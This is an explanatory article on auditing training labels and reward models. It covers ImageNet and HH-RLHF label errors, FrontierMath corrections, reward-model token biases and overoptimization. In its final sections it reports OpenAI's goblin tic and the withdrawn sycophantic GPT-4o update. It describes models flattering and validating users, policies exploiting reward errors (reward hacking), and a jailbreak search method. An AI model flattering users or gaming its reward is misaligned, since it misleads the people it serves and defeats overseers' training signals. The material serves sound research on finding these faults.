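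Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on the original and corrected test sets and found that correcting these errors barely changed the ranking. The ranking changed drastically when they scored the models only on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet-large matched the original wrong label on 19.6% of these images and the corrected label on 66.3%. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, matched the wrong label on only 6.5% and the corrected one on 82.4%. Scoring these images with the corrected labels instead of the original ones moved NASNet-large from first place to 29th and ResNet-18 from last to first.

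The reversal probably occurs because large models learn the labelers' habits, including their mistakes, and are marked correct for repeating them. The way the audit chose images may also explain part of it. The audit ranked ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, and the corrected label was always the class that model had proposed, so models that resemble ResNet-50 may have had an advantage.

Mislabeled images make up 2.9% of the test set after those without a clear answer are removed. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that if that share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A developer who chose between the two using the original labels would then pick the worse model.

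### Ranking human preferences

Preference labels are harder to audit because two careful people can disagree about which reply is better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and the crowd workers who supplied the company's preference data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ranked the labels in that data, HH-RLHF, a public set of about 170,000 comparisons.

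A reward model turns its scores for two replies into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Training adjusts the model so that this probability is high for the replies that people chose. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each pair, they took the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one and averaged this gap over the ten models. A gap of zero means that the models see no difference, and a negative gap means that on average they prefer the reply that the person rejected.

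In one pair with a gap of 9.16, which the formula converts to a probability of 99.99%, the person had chosen a refusal to give out a singer's home address over a reply that supplied one. In a pair with a gap near zero, both replies just asked someone who wanted a running routine what kind they wanted. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative gap, which means the models had failed to learn those labels even after training on them.

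To check whether the ranking tracked mistakes, Wang and colleagues ranked pairs the models hadn't trained on and had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of a group with gaps near zero (barely more than chance), and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps.

GPT-4 is itself an AI judge, so this doesn't prove that the human labels in the lowest group were wrong. In a separate comparison of model outputs, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 93% of the time. But that comparison didn't focus on pairs where people and reward models disagree.

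Wang and colleagues then split the training pairs into ten equal bands by gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest bands predicted human choices in the separate set worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The higher bands produced good models, although the highest band didn't produce the best one. The training loss of the highest band's model, the measure of error that training reduces, fell quickly to almost zero. They attribute this to the model learning superficial patterns that are enough to separate such obvious pairs.

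When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the two lowest bands, so that the rejected reply became the chosen one, models trained on those bands improved markedly. This is good evidence that many of the labels were backwards rather than arbitrary, because flipping arbitrary labels would gain nothing. Dropping low-ranked pairs also helped. Accuracy didn't decline as training went on when they trained only on pairs with large gaps. When they started from the lowest pairs and gradually added better ones, they needed a lot of good data to undo the harm.

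On the full data set, they compared ordinary training with versions that flipped the suspect labels or softened them, which means training the model toward a probability below 100% for the labeled choice. Ordinary training reached the highest accuracy on the original held-out labels. The versions with flipped or softened labels were more stable on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the original labels agreed. A developer who judged the reward models only by the original labels would therefore have kept the one that had learned the labeling mistakes.

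The repaired reward models also made later training steadier. With ordinary reward models, the policy moved away from its starting behavior abruptly late in training, while with the repaired ones it moved at an even pace. GPT-4 rated the resulting replies clearly better on harmful requests and better by a smaller margin on requests for help. These comparisons used only 100 prompts of each kind, and some of the gain could reflect preferences that GPT-4 shares with the reward models.

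### Checking the answers to FrontierMath

Both of these rankings need a pattern that repeats across items, and a test in which every question has its own answer doesn't have one. For example, FrontierMath, a test from the research organization Epoch AI, originally consisted of 350 unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest at research level. Knowing 349 of the answers doesn't help a model predict the 350th. Checking an answer by solving the problem again can take a specialist several hours, or days for the hardest problems.

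Epoch AI checked its FrontierMath problems with an AI-assisted review, followed by a human one. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. It released a corrected version on June 12. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, this version addressed errors in 42% of problems. A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. The figure could have risen from a third to 42% because the human reviewers found further errors, or because the second figure includes less serious ones.

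Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's own posts, reports that models' scores rose after the correction while their ranking stayed broadly similar. The old version had therefore probably been rejecting right answers from strong and weak models alike. As with ImageNet, many labels were wrong even though correcting them barely changed the ranking. The errors still mattered to anyone using the scores to measure how much mathematics the models could do, and in reinforcement learning a wrong reference answer would have rewarded the wrong response.

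### Raters who don't do the rating

Some wrong labels come from raters who never made an honest judgment. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI pays contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticize the replies, for example for flattering the user. A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some contractors had been using AI to do this work.

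Cox interviewed three people who work on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted to having used it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, described either picking responses at random or deliberately choosing the worst one to sabotage the training.

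These accounts come from a few anonymous people and don't show how many labels are affected or whether any model became worse. But one internal document mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors, so even a small share of dishonest raters could produce a lot of labels.

The three kinds of misconduct would look different to an auditor. A saboteur's labels on clear-cut pairs would mostly land at the bottom of a ranking like the one by Wang and colleagues, while a rater choosing at random would have about half of their clear-cut pairs there. An auditor can also compare raters with each other. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 73% among OpenAI's own labelers. At that rate, another rater labeling the same 50 pairs as a careful rater should agree on about 36 if also careful, 25 if choosing at random, and about 14 if always choosing the reply they think is worse. Chance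 can move these counts by up to about seven, so 50 pairs are enough to raise a suspicion but not always to settle it.

Labels that a rater copied from an AI model are much harder to find this way, because they are likely to be consistent and plausible. A reward model can learn them easily, so they would get large positive gaps. If enough raters copied labels, more of those at the bottom of the ranking would come from people who had read the replies and disagreed with the AI. According to the document that Cox obtained, reviewers should check a contractor's overall pattern of work for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. An auditor could not see any of these signs in the labels alone.

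### Hard items and shared mistakes

The main objection to ranking labels by a model's confidence is that the ranking measures how much the model disagrees with each label, and the model may disagree because it is wrong about a hard item. In the ten-set audit, the workers rejected about half of the flags, including those on a runway seen from inside a cockpit (correctly labeled "airplane") and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. When Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang ranked Amazon reviews, their model ignored most of the word order and flagged the ratings of sarcastic reviews as errors. For example, it predicted five stars for a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b."

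*Confident Learning* removed flagged items automatically and accuracy still went up, so these mistakes need not outweigh the benefit. But they aren't spread evenly. Automatic removal would take out sarcastic one-star reviews along with the real errors, leaving the model fewer examples of sarcasm to learn from. In a test set, it would remove hard questions and make the test easier. For preference labels, a negative gap may also come from a rater with an unusual but sincere opinion, and flipping the label would record the opposite of that opinion.

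Human review catches many of these cases, but the model's suggestion can also mislead reviewers. One ImageNet photograph of a camel spider was labeled "tick". The model suggested "scorpion", and the workers accepted the change, although a camel spider is neither. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had experts review some of the same images as the workers. The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with five for the workers, and more often concluded that neither label was right.

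The second part of the objection is more serious, because human review of the flagged items can't fix it. A model that has learned a labeling mistake repeats it in its predictions. Suppose emails 1 and 2 in the example are newsletters that the recipients had signed up for, and labelers marked most such newsletters as spam. The model has learned to do the same, so it gives both labels high margins, which puts them among the last to be checked. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch of this general kind on CIFAR-10, where the errors that confident learning flagged didn't closely match those that people recognized.

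The ImageNet experts also measured how much the ranking missed. They reviewed 1,000 images that confident learning had not flagged, one from each class, and found label problems in 16% of them, compared with 41% of the flagged images. The unflagged group is about eight times as large, so at these rates it contains roughly three-quarters of all faulty labels. Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to about 20%. In more than half of the unflagged images with problems, both the given label and the model's suggestion applied. The ranking still missed more than half of the images for which the experts preferred the model's suggestion to the given label.

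Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have a faulty label as unflagged ones, so the ranking is a good place to start checking labels. To find the errors that the ranking shares with the labelers, an auditor needs information that didn't come from the same labels. In the newsletter example, asking a few dozen recipients which newsletters they had signed up for would reveal the mistake.

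## A reward model scored on every possible one-word answer

Developers train a reward model on preference labels and then use it to train the policy, and the reward model can have systematic errors of its own. To find its highest and lowest possible scores, an auditor would have to run it on every possible response. This is impossible for replies of ordinary length but feasible for one-word answers.

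### How comparisons become scores

The audit of preference labels used the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, to turn two scores into a probability. Suppose a reward model scores one reply 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first reply is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%.

Training minimizes a loss, which for each pair is −ln(predicted probability of the person's choice). The loss is 0.20 if the person chose the first reply and 1.70 if they chose the second. Each training step pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice the person didn't make. That probability is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so the push is about 4.5 times as strong when the person chose the less likely reply.

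The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the label equally well. Both replies in a pair answer the same request, so adding a different constant to the scores for each request wouldn't change any prediction either. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and researchers choose one by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all the scores to sum to zero, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* shifts them so that the untrained policy's average score is zero.

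A reward model can also fit the labels perfectly and still be wrong about quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes raters who fall back on habits, such as choosing a familiar format, when they pay little attention. If reply A is better by 0.5 points but the habit adds 0.8 points to reply B, the fitted scores put B ahead by 0.3, and checking the fit would not reveal the mistake.

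### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and then sorted the tokens by score. The idea of scoring every token came partly from a programmer who had argued for testing mathematical functions on all four billion possible inputs.

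The ten models were publicly available and ranked high on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. Four were based on Google's Gemma 2 language models, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and six on Meta's Llama 3 family, whose vocabulary has about 128,000. Covering every two-token answer would require about 65 billion scores per question with the Gemma vocabulary.

The average score ranged from −30.4 for one model to 16.6 for another. A score of zero would be far above average for the first model and far below average for the second, so Christian and colleagues mostly compared rankings.

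Two of the models came from the same developer and still produced very different rankings:

| | Built on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Built on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top | "LOVE" 4.56, "felicity" 4.47, "sonder" 4.22, "HOPE" 4.16 | "freedom" 3.36, "LIFE" 3.20, "imagination" 2.84, "Opportunity" 2.64 |
| Near the bottom | "pathologist" −9.25, "ransomware" −9.38, "Hitler" −9.56 | ".startsWith" −10.75, "homosexuals" −11.31, ".assertFalse" −11.43 |

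The tokens that the Gemma-based model scored lowest were mostly slurs and words for violence, while those that the Llama-based model scored lowest were mostly fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggested that training for harmlessness had influenced the first model's scores and training for helpfulness the second's. But their later paper states that the developer trained both models on the same preference data, so the difference probably has another source.

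Both models gave some of their lowest scores to names of minority groups. "Homosexuals" came second from the bottom in the Llama-based model's vocabulary. Few nouns are good answers to the question, so a low score is expected, but that doesn't explain why the word ranked below thousands of meaningless strings. Christian and colleagues think that such names appear disproportionately in replies that raters rejected, for instance because the replies were hateful, and that the models learned to penalize the names themselves. Hate speech filters have made a similar mistake with words such as "Muslim". The explanation is plausible, but hard to confirm because the training data is poorly documented.

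### Finer distinctions among high scores

In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher, though this asymmetry was negligible in one model. To find out how high-scoring tokens differed from low-scoring ones, Christian and colleagues used lists of words that experts had rated for emotional tone, including one list with a scale from −5 to 5. In eight of the ten models, a one-point increase on that scale raised the score more among positive words than among negative ones.

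Replacing "greatest" with "best" in the question barely changed the scores. With "worst", negative words scored higher, as they should, and in five of the ten models the scores now distinguished more finely among negative words than among positive ones. Christian and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people chose between two vacations, one with striking advantages and drawbacks and one with few of either. People tended to pick the striking one both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel.

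They also suggest that asking raters only which reply is better, never which is worse, may leave reward models insensitive to differences among bad replies. They didn't test this by training models on answers to both kinds of question.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of the effect, so Christian and colleagues adjusted for emotional tone. After the adjustment, the effect was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence that frequency itself raises scores is therefore good for the "worst" question and weak for "best".

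### Comparison with human rankings

Such a question has no answer key, so Christian and colleagues looked for human rankings to compare with the reward models' rankings. They used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two Wikipedia items (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. The site had collected about 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 items from 12,515 users. The reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

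The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The models averaged 0.29 with the human ranking, or about 64% of pairs in the same order. They averaged 0.55 with each other, or about 78% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first.

| Item | Human rank | Average rank across the models |
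|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

Agreement was lower among the 100 items people ranked lowest (τ = 0.08, close to no agreement) than among the 100 they ranked highest (τ = 0.19). People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

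The website's users are volunteers who may not represent any wider population. They also see pictures and answer a vaguer question than the models did, so moderate disagreement is not surprising. These differences could easily explain a gap for "Electronics", but they explain less convincingly why "Black people" falls from near the top of the list to its lowest eighth. That drop, together with the group names at the bottom of the vocabulary rankings, is fairly good evidence of a systematic error.

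### Longer answers

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient, a search method that other researchers had developed to get around the safety training of language models. It starts with a filler string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to estimate which swaps will change the score most. Unlike the exhaustive search, it can miss the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

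In the small Gemma-based model, a marker for bold type followed by "LIFE." scored 9.45, which is 4.9 points more than "LOVE" alone. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 99% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical and contained emojis. One high-scoring answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" ended with "This famous response WINS!" The paper doesn't report scores for sensible answers of the same length, so it isn't clear that these strings score higher than good replies.

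"Jews" also appeared in the lowest-scoring short answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" questions. A developer would want a low score on the "worst" question, but low scores on both suggest that the model penalizes the word regardless of the question.

These searches don't show how the reward models grade normal replies. The score of the token ".assertFalse" hardly matters, because a policy asked for travel advice won't write it. But a penalty on a group's name could matter a great deal if it also applied to a paragraph about that group's history. An auditor could test this with pairs of full replies that differ only in which group they name, and automated searches for biases can make such comparisons on a larger scale.

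### Where the differences come from

Developers start each reward model from a base model, a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of base model explains differences such as whether reward models score "love" or "freedom" higher.

The researchers expanded the original three questions to 54 variants and used a dictionary in which psychologists had classified words. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "capability"), and communion words concern relationships ("family", "friends"). On positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. On negative questions, the pattern reversed. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged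 five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Two of the base models already showed the same difference before any preference training. Llama 3.2 gave relatively high probabilities to agency words as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma 2 gave them to communion words.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, using the same data and settings but different base models. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Training on more data reduced the gap, and with about 100,000 comparisons it became small. Even with that much data, a gap remained between these models and others built on Qwen, a third family of language models.

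Nobody can say whether "love" or "freedom" is the right answer, so neither ranking is an error by itself. But a reward model is supposed to represent the preferences in its training data, and two models trained on identical preferences shouldn't differ systematically. The difference doesn't come from the labels, so checking them wouldn't reveal it.

### Why training moves responses toward the top

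When developers use a reward model in training, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. The policy then maximizes

average score − β × drift,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the responses that the new policy writes. The best possible policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

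old probability × e^(score/β).

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that wrongly adds 10 points, and all other scores are equal. With β = 1, the phrase multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000, and responses containing it grow from 0.1% to 96% of the total. With β = 2, they grow to 13%. If β = 1 and the phrase instead subtracted 10 points, their share would fall to about one in 22 million, and subtracting 12 points rather than 10 would make no practical difference.

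Errors among the highest scores therefore have the most effect on what a policy writes. Errors in ranking very low-scoring responses matter less, but a policy will almost never write a good response that is wrongly scored that low. If the penalty on group names extends to full replies, a policy might learn to avoid mentioning those groups. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy in either study to see whether this happens. The 2026 paper treats the highest-scoring tokens as evidence of how trained models will behave, but under the formula, behavior also depends on the starting policy's probabilities.

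The best-known measurements of this process come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described how the gold score rises and then falls. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels. One way of optimizing against a small model was to generate n responses and keep the one it scored highest, which produces a drift of ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the drift, the gold score followed

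d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the small reward model. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. By d = 5 the whole gain has disappeared. They fitted this curve with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, ln d replaces the second d.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker. Adding a drift penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. It only made the policy stop sooner, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

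*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so collecting more preference data extends the safe range of optimization very slowly.

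### When a drift penalty doesn't help

A drift penalty is supposed to keep the policy near responses that the reward model grades accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no drift, yet be no better than the starting policy.

To see why, suppose a policy copies the starting policy except that it sometimes writes a response whose score is at least t because of an error. If it does so with probability 10/t, it gains at least about 10 points of average score. The drift this costs depends on how rare such errors were in the starting policy:

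| Chance of an error above t in the starting policy | Drift with t = 1,000 (written 1% of the time) | Drift with t = 1,000,000 (written 0.001% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^−t | 9.9 | 10 |
| Bell curve | about 5,000 | about 5 million |

In the first row, the policy can keep the same 10-point gain while making the drift arbitrarily small, by using increasingly large errors less and less often. Almost all its responses stay the same, so their true quality hardly changes. With lighter tails, the necessary errors are so rare in the starting policy that the penalty for using them stays high or grows.

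The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both score and drift would keep growing, which might still improve true quality. They also searched for strings that score highly under the reward model Starling 7B, whose scores on ordinary text had looked light-tailed. A policy that wrote their highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a drift of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 points, so the penalty would easily rule it out.

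The vocabulary study doesn't show heavy tails either. A long upper tail isn't necessarily heavy, and because the list counts every token equally, we can infer little from it about how often a policy would produce each score.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) provides newer evidence that optimization can create the problem. It describes an attack that exploited a reward model and, despite a KL penalty, produced scores with a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. The gold score rose sharply and then collapsed. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, another measure of drift, the upper tail was lighter and the gold score usually rose and then leveled off.

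Kwa and colleagues point out that putting an upper limit on the reward prevents this kind of failure. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead penalized steep gradients, which steers training toward policies where small changes have little effect on the objective. They found that reward models tend to be more accurate for such policies, and their method did better than a KL penalty across several experiments. In the human-preference experiments, however, a GPT model judged which replies were better, so that result depends on another automated grader.

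## Production rewards that favoured creature words and flattery

OpenAI has described two cases in which faulty rewards changed the behavior of ChatGPT after release. In one, its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. In the other, a model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for the check to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

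The fault lay in how often the word "goblin" appeared, so someone had to suspect the word and count it. No test result had dropped and no training metric had jumped, as expected when a habit affects only a tiny share of responses. Reading responses one at a time might not have helped either, because a single goblin, as OpenAI puts it, "could be harmless, even charming".

A count also needs a baseline. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs, and they recommend comparing its frequency with its frequency in writing that has a similar purpose and audience. Goblins could have become more common just because more people were asking for fantasy stories. OpenAI didn't find the increase especially alarming at the time.

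The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis showed that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy as elsewhere, based on each group's share of mentions divided by its share of responses (66.7/2.5 = 26.7 for Nerdy and 33.3/97.5 = 0.34 for everything else).

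OpenAI took the concentration of mentions among users who had chosen Nerdy as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have spread more evenly. The concentration alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible, because Nerdy's instructions called for playful language. But those instructions can't explain the third of the mentions that came from users who hadn't chosen Nerdy.

### Comparing responses to the same task

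Creature words had become more frequent from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it consistently gave higher scores to the responses with creature words.

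Comparing responses to the same task avoids mistaking differences between tasks for a preference for certain words. Suppose a reward gives every fantasy story 8 points and every answer about taxes 5, whatever words they contain. If there are equally many of each, and goblins appear in 20% of the stories and 1% of the tax answers, responses with goblins average 7.9 points and the others 6.3. A pooled comparison would suggest a preference for goblins, even though the difference within each task is zero.

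In OpenAI's audit, the personality reward tended to score responses with creature words such as "goblin" higher than responses without them in 76.2% of the datasets. This percentage doesn't measure how many responses contained the words. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the scoring advantage or the number of datasets.

There must have been at least 21 datasets, however, because 16 out of 21 is the fraction with the smallest denominator that rounds to 76.2%. If the words had no effect on the reward and each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more out of 21 would lean toward the words only 1.3% of the time. That overstates the evidence a little, since OpenAI picked this reward after looking at several. With ten rewards that the words didn't affect, at least one would look this lopsided about one time in eight. But the concentration in Nerdy had already pointed to the same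 reward, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word. A response with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Comparing pairs of responses that differ only in the metaphor would separate its effect from that of the response's general playfulness.

An algorithm such as GRPO compares responses to the same task, so goblins become more common as long as the responses containing them score higher, whichever of these features earned the points. The right repair does depend on which feature it was, because a reward for whimsical metaphors in general would produce other creatures once the goblins were gone. OpenAI did identify raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tic words.

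### How the habit spread to other personalities

OpenAI applied the personality reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblins also appeared without them. To find out why, it tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the instructions. As mentions increased with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if the rate tripled from 2% to 6% with the instructions, it would also roughly triple without them, perhaps from 0.1% to 0.3%.

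OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training and described how later training could reinforce the habit. In its account, the policy writes more responses with goblins because they earn more reward. Developers then reuse some of those responses as examples for a model to imitate, and that model produces goblins even more readily. OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Because the error was now in stored training examples, it could keep affecting models even if OpenAI removed the reward.

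*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of spread under controlled conditions. The researchers trained two small open models on responses that always included the word "Goblin", each time under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request), and then tested the models under other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it stayed largely confined to the prompt used in training.

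They repeated this with three other habits, including flattery. The further a prompt moved a model's internal state from its default, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other). These models learned by imitation, so the experiment bears more directly on the reuse of responses than on the reward. If OpenAI reused Nerdy responses as training examples under its ordinary instructions, the habit would probably spread widely.

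OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creature words, and filtered out training examples containing them. GPT-5.4 Thinking used those words less often once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI employees noticed as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction there to suppress the mentions. The instruction didn't change the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

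A filter based on words can remove good examples and miss bad ones. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so removing every example that contained the word would have discarded mostly good ones, while a filter limited to "goblin" would have missed the examples with "raccoon". The account gives no results for a model trained after the repairs, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

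### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, the model many ChatGPT users were talking to. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it had judged the model's behavior unacceptable and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty. Besides complimenting users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

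OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later explained that OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, and that the update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

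Changing the reward weights can change which reply wins, even if every individual score stays the same. Suppose a candid reply to a weak business plan gets 1.0 from the primary reward and 0.2 from the feedback reward, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.8. If feedback has 20% of the total weight, the candid reply wins by 0.84 to 0.64. If it has 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. An auditor who checked only the primary reward would find nothing wrong in either case, so auditors also have to examine the combined score that the policy is trained on.

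Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model on stored sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good, including those on behavior. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Data from such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

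But the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, training on the reward will push the policy towards flattery, and the test will then record an improvement. Two answer checkers that share a wrong reference answer have the same problem.

There is good evidence that people reward flattery. Wu and colleagues summarize an article in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They still liked and trusted the validating assistants more. A thumbs-up from one of these participants would therefore be a poor label for good advice, even though it would reflect a sincere preference.

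Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against good test results and favorable user data. It released the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

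OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality and other behavioral problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still says such feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

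The explanation for GPT-4o is less certain than the one for the goblins. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of how each reward scored flattering and candid replies to the same request, or a version of the model trained without the thumbs-up reward. Either would show how much that reward contributed.

### Searching for biases before training

In both cases, OpenAI looked for the cause after users had encountered the behavior. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, developed a way to search a reward model for faults before anyone trains a policy on it. They applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, a public reward model then ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

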